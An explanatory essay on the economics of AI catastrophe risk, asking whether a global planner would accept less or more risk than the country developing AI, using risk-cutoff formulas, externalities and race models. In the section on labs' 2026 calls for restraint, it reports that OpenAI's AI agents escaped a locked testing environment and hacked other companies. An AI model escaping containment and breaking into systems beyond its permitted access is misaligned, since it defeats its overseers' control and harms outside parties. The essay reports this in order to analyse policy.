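# Is the globally optimal level of AI risk lower than the level nations choose?

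## Background: risk, benefit and the idea of a global optimum

The globally optimal level of AI risk is the chance of catastrophe that someone weighing the welfare of every person on Earth would accept in return for the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. A nation that weighs only its own people may choose a different level. Few countries have the firms, chips and engineers to build the most capable systems, and whichever of them goes ahead (the developer country) decides for everyone else as well. People in other countries may die if the technology goes badly wrong, but they may also have higher incomes, better medicine and longer lives if it goes well. Counting these effects could make the globally optimal level of risk either lower or higher than the level the developer country chooses.

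The globally optimal level of AI risk is usually thought to be lower than the level nations choose, because a country that ignores foreign deaths will take too much risk. But the same country also ignores foreign gains, which pushes the other way, and many of the people who stand to gain are poorer and sicker than its own citizens. The stakes abroad are large in either case. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues point out that firms are building the technology mainly in the Global North, but its effects will probably be felt worldwide and fall disproportionately on Southern countries with weak state institutions and other long-standing vulnerabilities.

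### What could go wrong, and what could go right

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sorts possible AI catastrophes into three kinds: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI systems. A small group using AI to make a biological weapon would be an example of the first. Economists who quantify the risk mostly treat all of these as a single event, the death of everyone, which is far easier to model.

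Nobody knows how likely that event is. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner list expert guesses that range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points. Because the guesses vary so widely, Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk would be tolerable instead of trying to predict it. One can work out the highest acceptable risk without knowing the actual risk, much as a buyer can decide the most they would pay for a car before seeing its price.

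The potential benefits of AI include higher incomes and better health. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) illustrates the gain in income with growth of 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Incomes would then double in about seven years instead of 35. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers an AI that could provide cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old bodies to youthful condition. About 170,000 people now die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he counts their deaths as part of the harm of not having such an AI.

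AI's current benefits are more modest and less evenly spread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find useful applications in healthcare, research and education, but highly uneven adoption around the world. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This gap is a reason not to assume that whatever enriches the country developing AI will enrich everyone.

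### Effects that cross borders

An external effect, or externality, is a cost or benefit that falls on people the decision-maker does not count. The owner of a coal-fired power station, for example, pays for the coal but not for the damage that its carbon emissions do to farmers on another continent. Vaccination has an external benefit, because a traveller who gets a flu jab before flying also protects strangers abroad whom she might otherwise have infected. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* includes emissions and vaccination among its examples, and draws the standard lesson that people do too much of what harms others when they don't pay for the harm, and too little of what helps others when they aren't rewarded for it.

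Advanced AI has both effects at once, so the answer depends on the net external effect, meaning the benefits of a country's AI to foreigners minus the expected harm to them. If it is negative, the country developing the AI is taking risks that are not worth taking for the world as a whole. If it is positive, the country may be refusing risks that would be worth taking for the world. The external benefit depends on how much foreigners pay. If a clinic in Nairobi pays an American firm the full value of an AI diagnosis, the firm receives the whole gain and there is no external benefit. If the clinic pays a tenth of the value, most of the benefit is external.

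Economists define the global optimum as what an imaginary planner who weighs everyone's welfare would choose. They can then compare a nation's choice with the planner's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence. The leader weighs only its own ruin, whereas the planner counts the ruin of both rivals and therefore wants a bigger prize before anyone deploys the system. This comparison assumes a winner-takes-all race, in which the loser gets next to nothing even when all goes well. If the loser got a share of the prize, the planner would count that benefit too.

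### The risk cutoff

Expected welfare is the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Suppose for simplicity that the choice is a single gamble: go ahead with AI now, or do without it. Write W0 for welfare without AI, W1 for welfare if AI succeeds, and p for the probability that it kills everyone. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. He is free to do so, since the scale has to start somewhere, but it means that being alive must then count as something positive. Going ahead yields W1 with probability 1 − p and zero with probability p, so it raises expected welfare when

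(1 − p) × W1 > W0

or, rearranged,

p < 1 − W0/W1.

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still raises expected welfare, whether for a person, a country or the world. If success would raise welfare from 100 to 125, the cutoff is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. Going ahead gives an expected welfare of 112.5 at a 10% risk, which is better than the current 100, but only 87.5 at a 30% risk. Growiec and Prettner make the same comparison, as does Bostrom, whose simplest model measures welfare in years of life. He assumes that people today have an average of 40 years left to live, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. This gives a cutoff of about 97%.

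Only the ratio of W0 to W1 enters the formula, so the size of the population cancels out in a world of identical people who all gain and all die together. Jones points out that in his model, a larger population increases the number of lives at stake and the number of people enjoying the growth in equal proportion. A planner for eight billion people would therefore use the same cutoff as a planner for 340 million if everyone faced the same gamble, even though eight billion deaths are vastly worse than 340 million. Any difference between the national and the global optimum has to come from differences between people in what they gain, when they gain it or how the planner weighs them.

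A proper calculation of W0 also includes the illnesses, wars and other hazards that people would go on facing without advanced AI. Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery for a heart patient, who faces a small daily chance of death without the operation and a larger one during it. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person can simply decline to play.

Some catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, would leave people alive but worse off. If Wc is welfare in the catastrophe, the cutoff becomes (W1 − W0)/(W1 − Wc), which reduces to the earlier formula when Wc is zero. With the numbers above, a catastrophe that cuts welfare to 50 raises the cutoff from 20% to 33%. If the outcome is worse than death, Wc is negative and the cutoff falls below 20%. For example, it would be 10% if Wc were −125.

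### From money and years to welfare

Economists construct W0 and W1 from what people consume and how long they live, because nobody observes either one directly. To do this, they rely mostly on a few standard ideas.

*Utility* measures how good a year of life is for the person living it. It rises with consumption, but each extra dollar of consumption adds less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing marginal utility. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones illustrates this with the example of an extra thousand dollars, which is very valuable to someone poor and less so to someone rich.

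How fast the value of a dollar falls depends on *curvature*, which Jones writes as γ (gamma). The utility function he uses is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes life worth living at ordinary incomes. When γ equals 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c. An extra dollar is then worth a tenth as much to someone who consumes ten times more. With γ at 2 it is worth a hundredth as much. Above 1 there is a further change, because utility has a ceiling: the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so that even infinite wealth cannot lift utility past ū.

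Growiec and Prettner, who write the same parameter as θ, prefer values above 1, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. Their caution about it applies to the whole literature. The parameter describes both how people spread their consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept in exchange for growth, and it is far from obvious that the same value suits both.

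The *value of a life-year*, v(c), is what a year of life is worth to a person, measured in years of their own consumption. Formally, it is u(c) divided by the product of marginal utility and c. Jones starts from the values that economists commonly put on preventing a death in the United States, around $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left. That comes to about $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The $10 million summarises how people trade money against small risks of death; it does not mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that the figure implies a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's share of national income, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

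For small gambles, this gives a rule of thumb that a risk of death is worth taking if the lasting percentage gain in consumption exceeds v(c) times the risk. An average American, with v(c) at six, would want a permanent rise in consumption of more than 6% to accept a one-off 1% chance of dying. Large gambles require the full utility function, and any ceiling on utility limits the risk worth taking. If γ is 2 and v(c) is six, the average American already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that consumption can provide. Unlimited wealth would add the last seventh, so the highest risk of death worth accepting to receive it at once, with no gain in lifespan, is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. This cutoff is lower if W0 includes the growth that would have happened anyway. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and under it Jones finds that risks as high as one in three can be worth taking for growth alone.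 A poor person is much further from the ceiling and has a lower v(c), so the answer for an American may not hold for someone in Malawi.

The *discount rate* is the percentage by which benefits and harms count for less with each year of delay. At 3%, a benefit or harm 23 years from now has half the weight of one today; at 1%, halving takes about 70 years. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2% to 5% and list several possible reasons for discounting, including short-sightedness, fear of dying before the benefit arrives, and views about fairness between generations. The choice of rate matters to the global question because benefits may reach poor countries years after they reach the developer country, whereas a catastrophe could strike everywhere at once.

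### What "optimal" means

An optimum in this sense is the best trade-off between risk and benefit by a stated measure of welfare, so it depends on the measure. A 97% risk of annihilation is worth taking in Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only years of life, but a 15% risk is too high if only consumption counts and γ is 2. A planner must also choose how much weight to give each person's utility, and equal weight is only one option. Jones cautions in the SIEPR article that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Bostrom similarly warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his calculation covers only people who already exist, and that a verdict on what is best all things considered would have to include other factors.

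A cutoff is also the highest risk the planner would accept, not the level to aim for. If the cutoff is 20% and safety research could bring the risk down from 15% to 5% with few resources, the planner would want the research done first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this in its model. A growing stock of safety knowledge scales down the hazard, but producing it uses computing power that would otherwise go into more capable AI. The simple go-or-stop comparison fits best when the risk is already about as low as it will get.

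A favourable calculation also does not give a government permission to impose the risk. Bostrom's heart patient can weigh up the operation and consent to it, but people outside the developer country have not consented to the risk from AI. They might not agree to it even if they would gain on average.

Under expected welfare, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people find the first much worse. A planner who agreed with them would choose a lower cutoff than the formula gives.

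## The case that nations accept too much AI risk, and the case against it

Governments answer mainly to their own citizens. The United States has about 340 million people in a world of eight billion, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths, of which 3.4 million are American. If the US government counted only American deaths, it would leave out 96% of the expected harm. India and China have around 1.4 billion people each, and either government would still leave out more than four-fifths if it counted only its own citizens. Like the owner of the coal-fired power station, a government that ignores so much of the harm is likely to accept too much risk.

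Economists often make the same argument in terms of public goods. A public good benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. In the forum discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, one participant compares protection from extinction to a lighthouse, which helps every passing ship whether or not its owner helped pay for it. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh applied the idea to governments in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury). If one country pays for safer laboratories or better AI safeguards, the risk falls for every country, but only that country pays. Each government therefore has a reason to hope that others will pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect companies and research institutions to free-ride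 in the same way.

Competition between firms and short political horizons also lead to too much risk. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Mattias Polborn that assumes firms see enormous value in being first and can move faster only by taking resources away from safety. Politicians have little reason to prevent a disaster that would strike after they leave office, and people who are not yet born cannot vote. But both problems would exist even if the developer country were the only country on Earth, because its firms would still race each other and its politicians would still face elections.

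The standard argument works well for safety measures whose only downside is that they cost the country money, because foreigners share the protection and lose nothing. It works less well for delaying or forgoing AI, because foreigners then lose the benefits too. Suppose AI would raise welfare in the developer country from 100 to 110, with a 5% risk of killing everyone. The country goes ahead because its expected welfare rises to 104.5 (95% of 110). If foreigners get the same gain, they are better off too, and counting them multiplies both the gains and the deaths. If they gain nothing, expected welfare falls from 100 to 95 for more than seven billion people. The expected number of foreign deaths is the same in both cases, so we can't conclude from that number alone that the country is taking too much risk. The argument holds only if the net effect on foreigners is negative.

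Blomquist and colleagues recognise both sides of the argument. They note that some people regard AI itself as a possible global public good because it could benefit health and development, and they warn against safety requirements that would hinder its use in reducing poverty.

### Foreigners or future people?

Carl Shulman, who writes about catastrophic risk, made the standard argument in an online discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper *Existential Risk and Growth*. In Aschenbrenner's model, society maximises welfare by dividing its workers between producing consumer goods, which raises the risk of extinction, and producing safety, which lowers it. Shulman objected that this treats the whole world as a single decision-maker, which assumes away nearly all of the problem. He argued that such a world would have no nuclear weapons and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop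 COVID-19. "Externalities massively reduce the returns to risk reduction", he wrote, since even the largest states are only a small fraction of the world, and an individual voter is a far smaller fraction.

Another participant agreed that governments neglect foreigners, but thought their neglect of future people mattered much more. If the United States cared about people abroad as much as about its own citizens, it might pay ten times as much for a given reduction in extinction risk. If it cared only about Americans but gave future Americans the same weight as living ones, it would pay many orders of magnitude more. Population figures support this, since there are about 24 people alive for every American, whereas Leigh's lecture cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for everyone who has ever lived. But the comparison matters only to someone who thinks failing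 to create those people would be a loss.

Shulman replied that caring about the distant future makes both winning and safety more attractive. For example, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists wanted a preemptive war because they feared totalitarianism in the long run. He also thought the danger to people alive today was enough to justify plenty of spending on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue at length, on ordinary cost-benefit grounds and without appealing to future generations, that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes.

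Jones's work on AI supports the same conclusion. In his baseline calculation, as Leigh reports it, people who care only about themselves would want to spend more than 8% of GDP each year on reducing the risk. The figure assumes that the spending would reduce the risk. If it is even roughly right, a government that cared only about its own living citizens would spend far more than governments do now, so neglect of foreigners cannot be the main reason they spend so little.

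Shulman and his critic were discussing how much to spend on reducing risk, which can only benefit foreigners. Neither asked what foreigners would lose if the dangerous technology came later. Their exchange gives good reasons to think that nations spend too little on safety, but it offers little evidence on whether they would develop AI too soon for the rest of the world. Shulman put most of the blame on rivalry, in which a state fears being overtaken almost as much as it fears destruction.

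### Do developers already bear the risk?

A second exchange, in May 2025, bore more directly on whether the world would want slower AI. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, had described the rush towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the smartest people at nearly everything) as a coordination problem. Everyone might privately think it madness to race ahead without good safeguards, but nobody wants to hold back while others advance.

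Matthew Barnett disagreed, arguing that an AI developer cannot pass extinction on to others the way a factory can dump waste on people downstream, because its own engineers and investors would die too. The main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread well beyond the firm that developed it first. Each lab therefore already considers much of what a planner would. In his view, the labs appear to be racing simply because they disagree with their critics about how valuable growth is and how quickly the danger rises.

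Both his argument and the cancelling of population size in Jones's model require everyone to gain in the same proportion, which is doubtful. The founders of a successful lab would become very rich, while a farmer in Malawi would face the same chance of death for a benefit that might be small or arrive years later.

Shulman answered that developers also care about beating each other. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on what it sells while its competitors earn margins of 50%, and states fear what a rival would do with the most powerful AI. Each developer can reason that the others are at least as dangerous and that its own people would die in a catastrophe whoever caused it. It then weighs the advantage of being ahead against only the small risk it adds. When every developer does this, the total risk can become very high.

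Rivals can take too much risk even when a catastrophe would harm them equally. In a made-up example, two rivals each choose between a careful pace and a fast one. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful, and each rival that goes fast adds one percentage point. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 50. If there is one, both get nothing. Rivals moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a fast one has a 60% chance of beating a careful one. If both are careful, each can expect 67.5. If one speeds up, it can expect 71.2 and the other only 62.3, so the other does better by speeding up too. Each can then expect 66, less than the 67.5 they could expect when both were careful.

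The result depends on how much worse losing is than winning. With these numbers, neither rival gains by speeding up once losing is worth 90 instead of 50. Barnett expects the benefits to spread widely, which would put the world nearer to that case. Shulman thinks a company's profits, power and even survival depend heavily on who is ahead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find some support for both views in a model of two states. Each state either pauses work on superintelligence or races, and racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Loss of control would ruin both states, so neither can shift the harm to the other. Even so, if they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome. If they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, self-interest alone leads both to pause. A smaller advantage for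 the winner also makes a joint pause easier to sustain. The model includes only these two states, so it cannot show whether a pause would be good for anyone else.

By the end of the exchange, Barnett and Shulman disagreed less than it had seemed. Barnett accepted that competition speeds up AI and may lead labs to take more risk, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to make the best pace for society much slower than the actual one. Shulman put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more but did not want a permanent ban. He thought most leaders who expect to build such powerful systems would like a year or two for safety testing if they didn't have to worry about rivals.

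### When slowing down harms others

Barnett also pointed out that slowing AI can impose externalities. When a government does so through regulation, tariffs or export controls, people all over the world share the harm, while the politicians and lobbyists behind the measure get the credit. For example, an American rule could delay a new diagnostic system in Kenya, whose health ministry has no vote on the rule.

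Export controls fit this description best, because their purpose is to keep technology from people abroad. Blomquist and colleagues warn that American moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology could divide the world into haves and have-nots. The case is weaker for domestic safety rules, because any delay they cause also affects the country's own firms and patients, who can complain at the next election. Governments also get little credit for preventing a disaster. Leigh compares prevention to insurance, which costs money now and may never visibly pay out.

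A related worry is the *unilateralist's curse*. If any one of several developers can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if all the others think the danger is too great. Barnett replied that this is harmful only when the project is bad on balance. If it is good, the freedom to go ahead helps, and giving every regulator a veto would let the most pessimistic one decide.

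Even if the world would be better off with less AI risk, a country that slows down alone may not reduce it. Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down without an international agreement, its lead over China would shrink, leaving it less time to spare for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrived. Another participant thought this far from certain, since China might feel less hurry and slow down too, or might progress more slowly without American models to copy. Shulman saw some truth in the point about copying but still expected the gap to close. His argument supports a joint agreement over a pause by one country, and it is compatible with the view that current risks are too high.

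### The labs' calls for restraint in 2026

Barnett proposed a way to test whether developers are trapped in a race. If they wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for limits on the whole industry, even while moving as fast as they could. As far as he knew in 2025, they were not lobbying for such limits, which suggested to him that they didn't want AI to develop much more slowly.

Developers began to speak more cautiously in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, and later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

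A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, strongly endorses the request but stresses that it is about preparing for future coordination.

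In September some of them went further. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and monitoring (checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow the race alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

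All this counts at least partly against Barnett's view. A lab that asks for limits on everybody is presumably worried about what its rivals would do if it stopped, since a lab worried only about the danger of its own work could stop by itself, as OpenAI briefly did. Barnett could fairly answer that the breach and the rapid progress of 2026 had changed what developers believed about the danger, which is the kind of disagreement over facts he had emphasised. Worry about rivals and changed beliefs may both explain why labs asked for limits.

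Signing a letter also takes little effort, and many of the signatories do not decide what their companies lobby for. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company may also favour regulation because smaller competitors would struggle to comply with it. Sharpe, who wants a halt to AGI development, accepts that such regulatory capture is a valid concern but notes that many of the people warning about the risks are academics with no such interest.

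Even a sincere call for restraint is evidence only of what developers want. If every lab would rather slow down together, competition is pushing them to take more risk than they would choose jointly. But the level they would choose jointly could still be too high for people in other countries, who own no shares in the labs, or too low for those who most need the medicines that AI might produce.

Rivalry was also the American government's reason for pressing on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A government that reasons like this might accept more risk than is good for its own citizens, even apart from the effects on the rest of the world.

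## The condition that decides whether the global optimum is higher or lower

Even if a government resisted pressure from rivals and chose the level of risk best for its own citizens, the rest of the world might still prefer less risk or more. That preference depends on how foreigners' gains and losses compare with those of people in the developer country. The risk cutoff makes this comparison exact.

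### From one cutoff to many

Jones derives his cutoff, 1 − W0/W1, for a single population whose members all have the same gains and losses. The extension below to many countries is not in his paper, but it follows from his formula.

Give each country i a population Ni, and let Wi0 and Wi1 be the welfare of an average person there without AI and with successful AI. The country's own cutoff is

pi = 1 − Wi0/Wi1.

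The global planner multiplies each person's welfare by a welfare weight, ai, before adding it up. A planner who treats everyone equally sets all the weights to 1, while one who cares more about the worse off gives them larger weights. If a catastrophe kills everyone, going ahead at risk p is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × Σ(Ni × ai × Wi1) > Σ(Ni × ai × Wi0),

where Σ means the sum over all countries. By the definition of pi, Wi0 equals (1 − pi) × Wi1. Substituting this and rearranging gives the planner's cutoff:

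P = Σ(Ni × ai × Wi1 × pi) / Σ(Ni × ai × Wi1).

This is an average of the national cutoffs, in which each country counts in proportion to its population, its welfare weight and the welfare its people would have if AI succeeded. Welfare under success matters because each extra percentage point of risk lowers a country's expected welfare by 1% of what success would have brought it.

The global average cutoff is below the developer country's cutoff exactly when the average for the rest of the world is below it. The global optimum is therefore lower than the national one if foreigners would accept less risk on average than the developer country's citizens, and higher if they would accept more.

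For example, suppose two countries have equal size and welfare weights, and a welfare of 100 per person without AI. Success would raise welfare to 200 in the first country and leave it at 100 in the second, so their cutoffs are 50% and 0%. The planner's cutoff is 1 − 200/300, or 33%. It is closer to 50% than to 0% because people in the first country would have twice as much welfare as people in the second if AI succeeded.

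The gap between the cutoffs matters only when the actual risk falls inside it. If the developer's cutoff is 20% and the foreigners' is 10%, a 5% risk is worth taking for both and a 25% risk for neither. At 15%, the developer would go ahead even though foreigners would lose on average. Someone who thinks the risk is far below 10% can accept that the global optimum is lower than the national one and still see no harm in what the country is doing.

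### What population and welfare weights can change

When everyone gains in the same proportion, population cancels out, so Iceland would choose the same cutoff as China. If a country's cutoff differs from a global planner's for other reasons, population affects the size of the gap. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so the planner's cutoff would be very close to the foreigners' cutoff. For a country with half the world's people, the planner's cutoff would be roughly midway between that country's cutoff and the foreigners'.

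The gap comes from differences in the *proportional* gain in welfare. A rise from 100 to 125 and a rise from 40 to 50 both give a cutoff of 20%, although the first gain is two and a half times as large. Each person is comparing their own gain with their own life, so the formula doesn't treat the second person's life as less valuable. Someone whose life is harder may reasonably take a bigger gamble to improve it.

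Some people may lose even if AI succeeds. If AI took over the work of call centres in the Philippines and the workers found no jobs as good, their welfare might fall from 100 to 95. Their cutoff would be below zero, so they would be better off without AI even if it were perfectly safe. What foreigners pay for the AI they use also affects their cutoff, because W1 is what they have left after paying.

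Welfare weights cannot change the direction of the gap if all foreigners have the same cutoff. If the developer's cutoff is 18.8% and every foreigner's is 25%, the average lies between the two however heavily the planner weights either side. If some foreigners are below the developer's cutoff and others above it, the weights can decide the direction, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether the country is too bold or too cautious. Suppose the developer's cutoff is still 18.8%, but the rest of the world consists of two groups, with cutoffs of 10% and 25%, that would count equally in the average. The foreign average is 17.5%, so the global optimum is lower than the developer's cutoff. If the planner doubles the weight on the second group, the foreign average rises to 20% and the global optimum is higher.

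### An example with two countries

Suppose the developer country has 340 million people, each consuming 1 unit a year (about $40,000), and utility is logarithmic. Jones's figure for the United States is that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which makes the utility of a year of life in the developer country 6. Successful AI quadruples consumption, which adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) to utility at any income. Utility therefore rises to 7.39, and the cutoff is 1.39/7.39, or 18.8%.

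The other 7.66 billion people consume 0.15 units each, or $6,000, and their utility is 4.10. How much risk they would accept depends on the *pass-through*, the share of the developer's proportional income gain that they also receive. Proportional gains are measured in logarithms, so a pass-through of 50% means foreign consumption doubles when the developer's quadruples. The global cutoff in the last column weights everyone's utility equally.

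| Pass-through | Foreign consumption multiplied by | Foreigners' cutoff | Global cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 14.5% | 14.7% |
| 68% | 2.6 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 4 | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The global optimum equals the national one when foreigners receive 68% of the developer's gain in log consumption, which multiplies their consumption by about 2.6. If foreigners receive less than that, the developer would accept more risk than is optimal for the world, and if they receive more, it would accept less. If the developer country had half the world's population instead of 4%, the global cutoff in the bottom row would be 21.5% instead of 24.9%, still above the developer's own cutoff of 18.8%.

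The 68% is 4.10 divided by 6, the value of a year of life abroad relative to its value at home, each measured in years of the person's own consumption. It doesn't depend on the size of the boom. If AI multiplied the developer's consumption by ten, foreigners would still need 68% of the logarithmic gain, so their consumption would have to rise about 4.8-fold.

In dollars the requirement looks much less demanding. Each person in the developer country gains $120,000 a year when consumption quadruples, and each foreigner needs to gain only about $9,500, or 8% as much. The required pass-through is also lower for poorer foreigners. If they consume $2,000 a year, it is 50%, so their consumption would only have to double. Jones also concludes, without calculating it, that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards.

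The example assumes that the gains arrive everywhere at once, that nobody lives longer because of AI, and that incomes would not grow without it. If the gains reached poor countries later, the pass-through those countries need would be higher, while larger health gains abroad would lower it. The 68% also depends on logarithmic utility.

### When rivals share the prize

The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a version of the same rule, although the paper uses it for a different purpose. The model measures all payoffs in money. If the AI is safe, the follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. The leader also pays for the investment.

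Suppose the chance of failure is 10%, failure would cost each side 100, and the investment costs 5. If the winner takes everything, a planner would wait until the prize was worth 27.8, while a leader with no rival to fear would deploy at 16.7. A leader in a race would deploy at only 5.6, because the danger is the same whoever deploys first and therefore doesn't affect its decision.

If the follower gets 40% of the prize, all three thresholds are 27.8. If the follower gets half, a leader with no rival would wait for a threshold of 33.3, longer than the planner wants. This is because the leader bears the whole investment cost and half the danger but receives only half the prize. With these numbers, the paper's conclusion that a leader always deploys too early holds only if the follower's share is below 40%.

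The paper considers a *windfall clause*, which would oblige the winner to share part of its profits. It recommends setting the share somewhat too high, because waiting too long only postpones the gains, whereas deploying too early could ruin everyone. This is sensible if the gains are mostly money, but less convincing for medicine, since patients who die during the delay never benefit.

### Catastrophes that some countries survive better

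Extinction is equally bad for everyone in that nobody survives it. A smaller catastrophe could be much worse in some countries than in others, and poorer countries may have less protection.

Each country's cutoff is then the one given earlier for survivable catastrophes, (Wi1 − Wi0)/(Wi1 − Wic). The planner's cutoff is still an average of these, with Wi1 − Wic replacing Wi1 in the weights. The global optimum is lower than the developer's if the ratio of the gain from success to the loss from catastrophe is lower abroad, and higher if that ratio is higher abroad.

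Suppose someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills 10% of people everywhere, and the survivors go on living as they would have without AI. With full pass-through in the two-country example, the cutoff is 70% for the developer and 77% for foreigners. Both cutoffs are high because success raises income fourfold and most people survive failure. If the pathogen kills 20% of foreigners but still 10% of the developer's population, the foreign cutoff falls to 63%, which puts the global optimum below the national one. This happens whenever the foreign death rate is above about 15%. Unequal exposure can therefore reverse the answer even when foreigners receive the whole proportional gain.

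Pandemics suggest that such a difference is possible. During the influenza pandemic of 1918–20, death rates were much lower in Europe and North America than in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, according to *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries*. It lists poor access to medical care, crowded housing and malnutrition among the possible reasons. *Pandemic risk* cites a study estimating that an extremely severe pandemic would cost 12% of income worldwide but more than half of income in poorer countries.

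The evidence from COVID-19 is more mixed, because poor countries have younger populations and the disease mostly killed old people. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) adjusted for age, sex and existing illnesses, and predicted that 0.11% of infected people would die in western sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They treated the figures for poorer regions as lower bounds, because the underlying death rates came from countries with advanced health systems.

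That caution was justified. Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues found that an infected person of a given age was about twice as likely to die in a developing country as in a rich one. Overall death rates among infected people were roughly similar because those in developing countries were younger on average. A Brookings analysis of excess deaths, which include deaths missing from official counts, concluded that mortality in the developing world was similar to that in rich countries or higher.

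A pathogen designed to kill might not spare the young. Poor countries would then lose the advantage of having younger populations but still have weaker hospitals, and their death rate could plausibly be twice that of rich countries. Other disasters are harder to judge. A country with few electrical engineers would take longer to restore its power grid after a cyberattack, but a village that has never relied on the grid would lose less. On balance, survivable catastrophes probably lower the global optimum relative to the national one. How much they lower it depends on how likely they are compared with extinction, which nobody knows.

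### Spending on safety is a separate decision

So far the risk has been fixed, and the only choice has been whether to accept it. But governments can also pay to reduce it. Foreigners share the protection whether their cutoff is high or low, so a government that ignores them will spend too little.

A country can therefore be too cautious about deploying AI and still spend too little on safety. In the two-country example with full pass-through, a 22% risk is too high for the developer but acceptable to the planner, who would still pay to reduce it. If safety research lowered the risk to 18%, the developer would go ahead too. Foreigners would then get AI that they would otherwise have gone without, and at a lower risk, which gives them a reason to help pay for the research.

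Jones estimates how much selfish people should spend using a model in which they face a single risk of extinction about ten years from now and give up part of their income each year to reduce it. The right amount depends on the size of the risk, how well the spending works and how much people value the rest of their lives. His baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The remaining life of a typical American is worth about 180 years of consumption. On these numbers, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

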